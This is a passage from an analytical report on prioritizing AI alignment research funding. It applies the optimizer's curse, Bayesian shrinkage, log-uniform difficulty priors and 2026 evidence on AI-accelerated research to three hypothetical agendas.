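The foundation could copy this by having its staff score each agenda on the value of success and on how much one more researcher would raise the chance of success. The value of the post is the product of the two, so if staff score on a logarithmic scale, with each point worth a factor of ten, they can add the scores. They may not always need to agree on the weights. When the Denver police wanted a new bullet, the two sides argued about particular bullets until researchers had ballistics experts score each one on stopping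 power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. All but eight of the bullets were beaten by some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any sensible weighting would have chosen one of the eight. Staff can likewise drop an agenda that scores below A on every criterion.

The admissions staff do need to know whether each score should count for or against an applicant. The maze program got this wrong by rewarding closeness to the exit. The staff can be confident that good grades are a good sign, but it is much less clear whether quick, measurable progress is a good sign in an agenda that aims at a theory of agents.

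The outcomes Dawes studied were also short-term, such as grades and diagnoses. When critics said the results might change with an important long-range outcome, he replied that nobody had produced an example in 25 years. That is a fair answer to people who think experts would outperform the simple rules on harder questions. But it doesn't show that the rules would do well on those questions, and Dawes himself says the distant future is harder to predict.

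### Two attempts to value research

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere (2022) tried something closer to the foundation's problem. He asked six researchers connected with effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) to value 15 research documents, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory. An app showed the researchers two documents at a time, and they entered how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each researcher spent an hour or two on this.

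Sempere found the six orderings "pretty consistent", with a few exceptions. One researcher, for instance, valued one of his own pieces more highly than the others did. But the numbers behind the orderings differed widely. One researcher's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from the least to the most valuable document, and another's spanned 12.6.

The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin, for example, judged one document twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. That makes the first 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when he compared the two directly, he put the ratio at 33. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent, but in one place his values still implied a ratio of 10 by one route and 50,000 by another. Sempere had hoped to use the group's combined values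 as a stand-in for the truth, but afterwards he was less sure that he could.

These results fit the idea that people can rank research better than they can measure it. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost anyone would put Shannon's paper above a forum comment, and including such extremes makes any two judges' rankings look similar. The foundation's applicants have already passed some kind of screening and are probably much closer together.

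In a second experiment in 2022, Sempere asked six people with some knowledge of AI safety to value nine grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. Valuing past grants should be easier than predicting the value of new ones. Five of the judges used two methods. In one, they compared pairs of grants in the app, this time giving ranges. In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In many cases, a judge's 90% intervals for the same grant under the two methods didn't overlap at all. This would rarely happen if the judge's intervals were well calibrated.

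The group then held an hour's discussion, which one judge followed only through notes, and everyone estimated again. The new answers mostly agreed. For a grant to AI governance researchers at Oxford, all six intervals overlapped, but wide intervals overlap easily. On a scale where the nine grants together were worth about 100, one judge's interval for the Oxford grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Another judge, who thought the grant might have done harm, gave −16 to 54. A third gave 48 to 90, which overlapped with the second only between 48 and 54.

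Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, and a little arithmetic shows why it is so weak. Let s² be the variance of each judge's error, variance being the square of the standard deviation, and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The average of n judges then has an error variance of

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

With six judges and ρ = 0.5, the error variance of the average is 0.58 s², so averaging helps. Suppose the judges then defer to one another in the discussion without learning anything, and ρ rises to 0.9. The variance among their answers, s² × (1 − ρ), falls from 0.5 s² to 0.1 s², so they agree much more closely, but the error variance of their average rises to 0.92 s².

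Discussion can also give some judges facts they lacked, which lowers s² itself. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which of these happened. Sempere suggests having a separate group estimate independently and comparing the results. That would catch deference within a group, but not mistakes the whole field shares.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if each of the foundation's estimates were unbiased, the estimate for the agenda it chose would usually be too high, because an agenda is more likely to rank first if the staff happened to overestimate it. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), and called the gap between what a decision-maker expects and what she gets "postdecision surprise".

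In a simulation with three options, they gave every estimate a random error with a standard deviation of one and varied the gap between the options' true values. Their first figures for the disappointment were too small because of a mistake in the simulation. These are some of the right ones, from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* the paper (2007):

| Gap between one option and the next | Chance of picking the best | Average disappointment |
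|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The table applies to crude estimates if gaps and errors are measured in factors of ten. If the staff's errors have a standard deviation of one factor of ten, and the best of three agendas is ten times as good as the second, which is ten times as good as the third, the gap is 1 and the staff pick the best agenda 73% of the time. Their estimate for the agenda they pick will typically be about three and a half times too high. If the steps between agendas are hundredfold, they pick the best one 92% of the time. If the steps are only twofold, the gap is 0.3 and they pick it a little under half the time, which is still better than the one in three expected from choosing at random.

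A closely related problem in auctions is the winner's curse. When several companies estimate how much oil lies under a tract of land, the one with the most inflated estimate tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a review of selection under noise and bias, reports that in the 1969 sale of drilling rights on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

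A disappointing result doesn't prove that the choice was bad, however. In *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that the curse is an overly optimistic view of the value and doesn't mean that the optimizer is deciding badly. For the ten agendas with r = 0.3, the error variance of the estimates is about ten times the variance of the true values. The top-ranked agenda will have an estimate about 5.1 standard deviations above the mean, but its true value will be only about 0.46 above. A board that took the estimate literally would conclude that the grant had fallen more than 90% short, even though the agenda was a better choice than one picked at random. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomized experiments, likewise treats picking the best option and estimating its value as separate aims that need different corrections.

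If all the estimates are equally noisy, the curse doesn't change their order. It starts to change the choice when some are much noisier than others, as they surely are for A and C. If monitoring projects and theory projects have the same range of true values, but the staff's errors about theory are larger, more of the highest and lowest estimates will belong to theory projects. A funder who picks from the top of the list will then mostly fund theory simply because the staff know less about it. In *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one commenter cites a 2012 paper by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, which found that when reliability varies enough between options, the top-ranked one can be predictably the wrong choice. The commenter worries that this applies to comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers to poor people.

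### Karnofsky's correction

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained how to correct for some estimates being noisier than others in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. A beer-rating site he describes gets this result by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the site's average, to every beer's real reviews. The new restaurant would score 3.97 under that rule, and the older one 4.70.

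For charities Karnofsky used a more general version, whose mathematics GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, to write up. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution for an option's value that a person writes down before looking at the specific evidence. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, and each gets a weight of one divided by its variance. For a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, this simplifies to

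adjusted value = estimate / (1 + error variance).

Suppose the foundation scores each agenda's value relative to the average, which is set at 0. It puts A at 3, with an error variance of 1, and C at 6, with an error variance of 9. The correction shrinks A's estimate to 3/2 = 1.5 and C's to 6/10 = 0.6, so C's estimate goes from twice A's to less than half of it.

Karnofsky also pointed out that an extravagant claim can deserve less weight than a modest one. Suppose someone claims an action has value X, and the standard deviation of the claim's error is also X. The adjusted value is X / (X² + 1), which peaks at 0.5 when X is 1 and then falls, so a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1. In another post on the same model, GiveWell considered adding a second, independent estimate that also equals X and is just as rough. This halves the error variance and raises the peak to about 0.7. Checking a surprising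 estimate with an independent method can therefore raise a speculative agenda's adjusted value more than revising the first estimate upward.

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in a comment that people should adjust their estimates, but he objected that real values often don't follow a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale. The distribution's shape matters when payoffs may be huge. If the foundation's numbers are powers of ten, A's estimate of 3 means a thousand times the typical agenda and C's estimate of 6 means a million times. The formula then gives medians of about 32 times typical for A and 4 times for C. But a funder who wants the highest expected value should compare means, which are about 119 for A and 43 for C. A still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from a factor of eight to nearly three because C's greater remaining uncertainty leaves more room for an enormous payoff.

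### When nobody knows the size of the error

Christian Smith, a former research analyst at GiveWell, thinks that corrections of this kind are usually unrealistic. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he accepts that they may work well for an organization with plenty of past estimates and precise measurements of how the same projects turned out. For most of the causes that effective altruists care about, he writes, "The necessary data doesn’t exist." In his view, people who make up a prior to replace the missing data are solving a hard problem with something they don't have. He quotes Karnofsky's admission that a formal calculation is rarely reasonable, and finds it odd to claim to have a prior but be unable to calculate with it.

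The foundation lacks the records to estimate either of the formula's variances reliably. It guessed an error variance of 9 for agenda C, but it has no list of past theory projects that compares estimated payoffs with actual ones. If the true variance is 2, C's estimate of 6 shrinks to 6/3 = 2.0, which puts C back above A's 1.5. The staff would then have reversed their ranking because of a wrong guess.

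The prior's spread is just as much of a problem. David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, worked through an example in which an estimate of $100 per life saved puts a charity in the top 5%. The prior expectation is about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, but about $260 if they span only one.

Christian Smith is right that the foundation can't calculate the correct discount. But leaving the estimates unadjusted assumes an error variance of zero, which is certainly wrong for agenda C. C's adjusted value equals A's when 6 / (1 + v) = 1.5, where v is C's error variance, so C ranks above A only if v is below 3. The staff therefore don't need the exact variance. They only need to judge whether it is above or below 3, and they can argue about that with evidence.

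Some of the evidence is easy to collect. If one person estimates the same thing twice by different routes and the answers differ by d factors of ten, half of d² is a rough estimate of the error variance. Yagudin's 400 and 33 differ by 1.08 factors of ten, which gives a variance of about 0.6. Leech's 10 and 50,000 differ by 3.7, which gives about 6.8. The first is well below 3 and the second well above, but single pairs like these prove very little. A few dozen repeated estimates would give a usable figure for this kind of noise. That figure would be a minimum, because a mistake shared by both estimates doesn't show up in the difference.

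Christian Smith advises looking at an opportunity through several different models, asking experts who think in different ways, and funding some work whose results come back soon enough to test the models. Karnofsky also puts more weight on conclusions that unrelated lines of analysis support. If agenda C looks good only on one chain of guesses and A looks good however the foundation's staff approach it, they have a reason to favor A without having to specify a variance. Neither procedure, though, gives them an exact discount for C.

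### Work whose payoff is easy to state

Random errors tend to cancel when several judges work separately, but an error that always favors the same kind of work doesn't. Such an error could favor agenda A, because its team can state its payoff in a sentence and the mathematicians of agenda C can't. A reviewer who can't picture a benefit may well score it as small, and a committee that has to defend its grants to donors has a further reason to prefer the agenda it can explain, whether or not that agenda's payoff is bigger.

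Suppose four agendas apply for funding. Two are near-term, with true values of 1 and 2 units, and the staff estimate them at 5 and 6. The other two are long-term, with true values of 3 and 4, and the staff estimate them at 2 and 3. The staff rank each pair correctly, but across all four agendas the correlation between estimate and truth is −0.71. They fund the agenda with the highest estimate, which is worth 2 units, while a random choice would have been worth 2.5 on average.

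So r can be positive within each kind of work and negative between them. A funder could easily miss this, because the forecasts it gets to check are about near-term grants, and those forecasts would still rank the grants well enough. More judges wouldn't help if they all found the same payoffs easy to picture.

This bias counteracts the optimizer's curse, because noise pushes speculative agendas to the top of a list and the preference for payoffs that are easy to state pushes them down. A funder that invites bold proposals and takes their numbers literally is probably affected more by noise, while one that asks every applicant for measurable results in two years is probably affected more by the preference for easily stated payoffs. If the second funder also applies Karnofsky's discount, it may penalize long-term work twice, first because its staff underrate the work and again because their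 estimate is uncertain.

The prior can add to the damage. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), a paper on online experiments, simulated the effect of a wrong prior mean. As the true effects grew larger, the shrunken estimates got worse and estimates taken at face value got better. If successful theories of agents are worth far more than most research, a prior drawn from most research will pull down the estimate for agenda C however good its case is.

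The foundation can avoid part of the problem by ranking near-term and long-term agendas on separate lists, so that each list compares agendas whose payoffs are about equally hard to state. The drawback is that the best-looking of five agendas lies only 1.16r standard deviations above its group's average, compared with 1.54r for the best-looking of ten. In the example, the staff would be left with the near-term agenda worth 2 and the long-term one worth 4. Comparing their raw estimates of 6 and 3 would be the wrong way to choose between them. The break-even method suits this step better, since it makes the staff state how much more a theory would be worth than a tool, and how likely the theory would have to be.

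## Explicit priors for problems of unknown difficulty

To compare agenda C with agenda A, the foundation needs a rough estimate of C's chance of success before the deadline, but it has no record of similar projects to base one on. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a prior for this situation. He designed it for one-off problems, which only need to be solved once and don't belong to a large family of solved problems. The staff supply rough limits on how hard the problem might be, and a short formula gives the chance of solving it with a given amount of work.

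### An equal chance for every factor of ten

Cotton-Barratt assumes, for simplicity, that a problem has a fixed difficulty, D. Researchers solve it completely once the total effort by everyone who has worked on it, counted here in researcher-years, passes D, and before that they have nothing. Real researchers differ in ability and some get lucky, but he doesn't expect this to change the answer much.

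For the problems he has in mind, nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten. His rough test for this is that no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing D. Someone this unsure has little reason to think that a theory of agents will take 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years rather than 10,000 to 100,000. The simplest prior gives every tenfold range, up to some ceiling, the same probability. Statisticians call this prior log-uniform because its graph is flat on a logarithmic scale.

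Suppose researchers have already put in z researcher-years without success, and the problem is certain to be solved before total effort reaches the ceiling, y. Then D must be greater than z, so all the probability lies between z and y. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from z to y is ln(y/z), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the distance from z to a total effort of t is ln(t/z). The chance that the researchers will have solved the problem by the time total effort reaches t is therefore ln(t/z) / ln(y/z).

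Some problems never give way. When a reader raised this, Cotton-Barratt suggested working out the chance as if the problem were solvable, then multiplying by the probability that it is. Write p for the probability that D is below y. The chance of success by effort t is then

p × ln(t/z) / ln(y/z)

until t reaches y, after which it stays at p.

Every doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the probability of solving the problem. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 helps as much as going from 200 to 400, which takes twice as much additional effort. Returns diminish entirely because we don't know how hard the problem is, not because researchers get worse or run out of ideas.

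### Agendas A, B and C

Here are some invented inputs for the foundation's three applicants. Effort by the deadline is what each agenda would reach without the new post.

| Agenda | Effort so far (z) | Effort by the deadline (t) | Ceiling (y) | Chance it is solvable below the ceiling (p) | Chance of success by the deadline | Added by one more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 800 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 48% | 0.043 points |
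| B | 500 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.6 | 9% | 0.013 points |
| C | 100 | 200 | 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 3% | 0.022 points |

A's effort will grow fourfold, and its ceiling is ten times today's effort. The logarithm of 4 is 60% of the logarithm of 10, and 0.8 × 60% is 48%. C's effort will double, and its ceiling is ten thousand times today's effort, so the same calculation gives 3%.

The last column, in percentage points, is calculated from the slope of the formula at t, which is p / (t × ln(y/z)). One more researcher-year raises the chance of success more in C than in B, even though C's total chance is a third as large. This is because C is a much smaller field, so the extra year is 1/200 of its effort by the deadline, compared with 1/1,000 of B's.

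This makes a big difference to where the post should go. A and C already have staff, so the foundation should compare what the extra researcher would add to each. An extra year adds twice as much chance of success in A as in C, so C is the better choice if its success is worth more than twice A's. If it is worth ten times A's, C is five times as good a choice. For B to be a better choice than A, its success would have to be worth more than 3.3 times A's. If neither A nor C could go ahead without the post, A would be the better choice even if C's success were worth ten times as much, because C would need at least a tenth of A's chance, or 4.8%, and has only 3%.

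I wouldn't put much weight on A's 48%, if only because A fails Cotton-Barratt's test.

A has 80% of its probability in a single factor of ten, from 200 to 2,000 researcher-years. Someone who knows that much can probably make a better estimate from how long other monitoring tools took to build. B has 30% in each factor of ten, which is right at the limit, and C has 10%. The prior suits C best because the staff have the least other evidence about it.

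### Which mistakes change the answer

C's ceiling of a million researcher-years is close to arbitrary, but changing it has little effect on C's chance. If the staff cut the ceiling a hundredfold, to 10,000, the chance only doubles, to 6%. If they raise it a hundredfold, the chance falls to 2%. Two officers whose ceilings differ by a factor of ten thousand would therefore get chances that differ only by a factor of three.

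Even that overstates the effect in some cases, because it holds p at 0.4. An officer might instead lower the ceiling to ignore anything that takes more than 10,000 researcher-years. Half of C's 40% lies beyond that point, so p falls to 0.2, but the chance of success by the deadline is still 3%.

A mistake about the floor is much more serious. Suppose a theory of agents depends on a branch of mathematics that doesn't exist yet, and nobody could finish it in under 1,000 researcher-years. C will have had 200 by the deadline, so its chance is zero, and one more researcher-year adds nothing. Cotton-Barratt lists known floors among the cases where his approximation fails, such as when a problem includes a large amount of predictable work on top of the part whose difficulty nobody knows. If the staff think there is an even chance of such a floor, they should halve C's 3%. It is probably worth asking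 C's mathematicians whether they can imagine finishing with 200 researcher-years, and how.

The staff also have to decide what counts as effort so far. C's figure of 100 researcher-years leaves out decades of work in logic and game theory that its mathematicians rely on. If 900 researcher-years of that work count, z is 1,000, and the 100 still to come before the deadline add only 10%. C's chance then falls from 3% to 0.6%. There is no rule for how much of the older work to include, and this is a bigger weakness of the method than the arbitrary ceiling.

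Failure by the deadline should also lower p. If A reaches 800 researcher-years without success, the chance that it is solvable below its ceiling drops from 80% to 61%. For C, the same update lowers the chance only from 40% to 38%, because C would very likely still be unsolved by then even if it were solvable.

### A prior without a ceiling

Cotton-Barratt also considers someone who has no idea of the scale of the difficulty, and so can't name a ceiling. Such a person's prior should look the same whether she counts effort in hours or centuries, which implies a power law. After z researcher-years of failure, this becomes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that D is greater than t is (z/t)^α. Fallenstein and Mennen had earlier proposed this distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. With p for the chance that the problem is solvable at all, the chance of success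 by t is

p × (1 − (z/t)^α).

α controls how much probability the prior puts on very high difficulties. Leaving p aside, the next researcher-year has a chance of about α/z of solving the problem, compared with 1 / (z × ln(y/z)) under the log-uniform prior. The two match if α is 1/ln(y/z). With that α, the Pareto version gives C 2.9% instead of 3.0% and B 8.4% instead of 9.0%. A drops from 48% to 36%, because a prior without a ceiling puts much of A's probability beyond 2,000 researcher-years.

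Few people have an intuition for α. If α = 1, a solvable problem has a 50% chance of being solved in the next doubling of effort, and C's chance would be 20%. Cotton-Barratt suggested estimating α from a very broad class of solved problems. When a reader asked whether the difficulties of any set of solved problems follow a Pareto distribution, Cotton-Barratt referred the question to Fallenstein and Mennen. He thought people would find it easier to name a plausible ceiling, which seems right, and errors in the ceiling also matter little.

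### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt worked out what a chance of success is worth. Let B be the benefit of having the solution a year earlier. The next unit of effort has a chance of p / (z × ln(y/z)) of solving the problem, so doing it this year instead of next is worth

B × (1/z) × p / ln(y/z).

The three terms correspond to scale, neglectedness and tractability, which GiveWell and the careers organization 80,000 Hours had already been using to compare causes informally. B is the scale of the problem, 1/z is larger when fewer people have worked on it, and p / ln(y/z) measures its tractability. Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce their framework. He added a correction factor for problems where the log-uniform prior is badly wrong, such as sending people to other stars, which nobody could do soon at any level of effort.

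His worked example is nuclear fusion. Other funders will keep paying for fusion research, so an extra dollar mainly brings the solution forward. If the world is spending R dollars a year when the solution arrives, the extra dollar brings it forward by 1/R years. Cotton-Barratt averages this over the possible dates of success, assuming that spending grows at a steady rate. The growth rate then cancels out, and the benefit per dollar is roughly

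B × p / (R × ln(y/z)),

where R is now the current annual spending. He guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion and that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year. He also guessed that there was a 50% chance of success by the time total effort reached a hundred times its present level. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the benefit is (1,000 × 0.5) / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 for every dollar spent.

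He took this as a sign that the world may be underinvesting in fusion and that a more careful calculation would be worthwhile. If the ceiling is a thousand times present effort instead of a hundred, the benefit falls to $14, and if the ceiling is only ten times present effort, the benefit rises to $43. But if success is worth $100 billion a year, the benefit falls to $2.20. A better estimate of the value of fusion power would therefore improve the calculation more than a better estimate of the ceiling.

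The version with a deadline is the right one for alignment research, and the deadline is why the floor matters so much. With steadily growing effort and no deadline, a floor of 1,000 researcher-years would cut the value of an extra year on agenda C by a factor of about 7.5, but the same floor would make that year worthless if the deadline came after only 200 researcher-years of work.

Agenda B might be better described as a field of hundreds of separate problems than as one problem with one threshold. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt argued that such a field also has roughly logarithmic returns. If the difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, and easy problems are worth as much on average as hard ones, each doubling of effort adds about the same benefit. One of his examples has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Researchers who work on all of them in parallel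 have solved 16 after 200 units of effort and 58 after 1,000. B may well be a new field where one discovery is worth far more than the next best. The argument doesn't cover fields where discoveries differ that much in value, and the approximation can be inaccurate when a field is new.

### Kwa's hundredfold range

Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that thousandfold differences in tractability are rare. This is relevant to an officer who agrees that C's success would be worth far more than A's, but objects that C may be a thousand times less tractable. Kwa defines tractability as the share of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it, and takes 10% as a baseline.

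A problem ten times less tractable than the baseline would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance of success. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory would have better odds than this. He writes that such an increase would give humanity a far better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved with the next doubling of resources, but people rarely find such problems that are also important and neglected. So most problems lie within a factor of ten of the baseline.

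The foundation's agendas fall well within this range. Doubling effort adds 24 percentage points for A, 9 for B and 3 for C, so the most tractable agenda is only eight times as tractable as the least. This ratio follows from the inputs, all of which assume logarithmic returns.

Kwa makes the same assumption and says where it fails. Clearing a pile of trash from a backyard has constant returns, because each truckload removes as much as the last. Other problems may be impossible, or no one may know how to approach them, and he thinks both could be true of teleportation. In the comments, Cotton-Barratt called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior" and said that people who understand a problem's structure can depart from it. His example was the COVID vaccine, where the floor on useful spending was obvious. Going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because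 neither sum could pay for getting a vaccine to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance of success.

Agenda C may not have a plan of attack. One commenter cited Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had said that the institute saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem of AI risk. The institute did much of the early work on mathematical theories of agents. Kwa's argument doesn't apply to C's mathematicians if they can't say what they would try to prove first.

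Another commenter suggested that extreme neglect can be a sign that a problem is hard to make progress on. This weakens the case for C, and the formula doesn't account for it. C scored higher than B because it is a small field, but it may be small because good mathematicians looked at it, found no way to make progress and left. If so, the field's small size, which led the staff to enter a low z, should also lead them to lower p.

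### Turning effort into dates

To get a payoff time from the formula, the staff need to guess how fast effort will grow. If C's total effort doubles every two years, its chance rises by an average of 1.5 percentage points a year. If effort doubles every six months, the chance rises by 6 points a year. When the deadline is uncertain, the staff can use the average number of doublings before it, as long as the chance stays below the ceiling. If the deadline is equally likely to come after one doubling or after five, the average is three, and C's chance is 9%.

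AI systems that do research could make the doublings come much faster. Suppose they raise the total effort on each agenda to 64 times today's, which is six doublings. This would take twelve years at two years per doubling, or three years at six months per doubling. A would reach its limit of 80% along the way, while B would reach 54% and C 18%. The staff don't need to know the exact multiple. At 16 times today's effort, B would be at 36% and C at 12%.

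But the same AI labor would speed up the research that makes AI more capable, and so bring the deadline closer. Suppose the deadline arrives after a certain amount of capabilities research, and AI speeds up that research and alignment research equally. Then alignment researchers get no more done before the deadline than they would have without AI, so the chances stay at 48%, 9% and 3%. The chances rise only if AI labor helps alignment research more than capabilities research, either because alignment gets a bigger share of that labor or because it makes better use of it.

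### How much research AI was doing in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from internal records into 542 categories and subcategories, and Claude itself then rated how automated each one was.

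The share of tasks that Claude led doesn't directly measure how much more work the staff can do. If those tasks used to take 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the same staff would get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work, which is less than half a doubling. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or lower, since supervision takes time.

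The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and measured results instead of tasks in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

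If capabilities grow with the logarithm of effort, doubling the rate of progress means effort doubles twice as often, so six doublings would take six years instead of twelve. This is a rough conversion because progress also depends on computing power. METR was also measuring how fast the deadline is approaching, rather than how fast work to meet it is progressing. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In that time, even an agenda whose effort doubled every six months would get only two doublings.

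Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly. A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements leave different impressions, but both could be true if progress would have slowed without AI.

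Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much work AI can take over. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that AI could complete in practice inside OpenAI and Google with the length implied by benchmark trends. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark trends implied tasks 33 times as long as those AI could complete at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those it could complete at Google.

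None of this is close to a sixty-fourfold increase in total effort. But it describes the second half of 2026, and Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a funder whose deadline is several years away shouldn't rule out such an increase.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI labor can count as real effort on a very hard problem. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was one of Kwa's two examples of extreme difficulty. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described Claude's attempt to prove it. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

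On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

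The proof came three months after the failure, which fits the assumption that a problem becomes solvable at a threshold, with little warning beforehand. This is also a reason not to dismiss agenda C merely because it has produced no results yet. But this is one famous success, and we have no count of the hard problems that AI failed to solve that year.

It is also a very favorable case for AI labor. Mathematicians had agreed since 1859 on what to prove, and a computer could check whether a proof was correct. Agenda C's mathematicians could use the same tools to check theorems about agents, but not to check whether their definition of "agent" helps make AI systems safe.

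The proof's unreadability is a warning for agenda B. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The hypothesis is true whether or not anyone can follow the proof, but B's researchers want to trace why a network does what it does, and a correct explanation of that length wouldn't let them.

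### When success is hard to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is their own trial, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a small sample, and graders who have already answered a question may be hard on a different approach, but the contrast between the agents' engineering and their research is striking.

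In November, METR found something similar in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The scoring result matters for agenda C because an AI that could reliably score conceptual arguments could check much of C's work.

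Claude's research judgment is improving, though. In an internal Anthropic experiment, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. A next step is a much smaller decision than a research direction, but researchers make many of them.

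The staff can allow for all this by asking how much of an agenda's work still needs people. Suppose each agenda keeps its planned human researchers, and AI does the rest of the work instantly and for free. If people must do half the work, each year of human work yields two years' worth of effort, and if they must do a tenth, it yields ten.

| Share of the work that needs people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
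| All of it | 48% | 9% | 3% |
| 50% | 68% | 14% | 5% |
| 10% | 80% | 31% | 10% |
| 1% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

The rows needn't be the same for every agenda. A's monitors are easy to test, so AI can check its own designs, and people may soon have to do only a tenth of the work. People working on C may have to do half, because most of their work is deciding whether a definition is any good. Those shares would put A at 80% and C at 5%.

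This is an argument against giving A the new researcher, because the agenda that AI helps most may benefit least from another person. If AI labor will take A to its limit before the deadline anyway, one more human year adds nothing to its chance of success. In C, a year that AI doubles in value adds about 0.029 percentage points, compared with 0.022 without AI.

The formula also rules out every difficulty below z because it assumes the researchers would have noticed if they had succeeded. C's researchers might not have noticed, and no amount of labor fixes that problem. Somebody may already have published the right theory of agents, but the field has no agreed way to recognize it. AI labor could make this worse by producing more theories than anyone can assess. If AI writes fifty plausible theories in a month and a mathematician needs a year to assess each one, checking them all would take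 fifty researcher-years. Before the staff count any AI labor toward C's effort, they should ask its mathematicians how they would tell a right theory from a wrong one and how long that would take.

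## How forecasts about research have turned out

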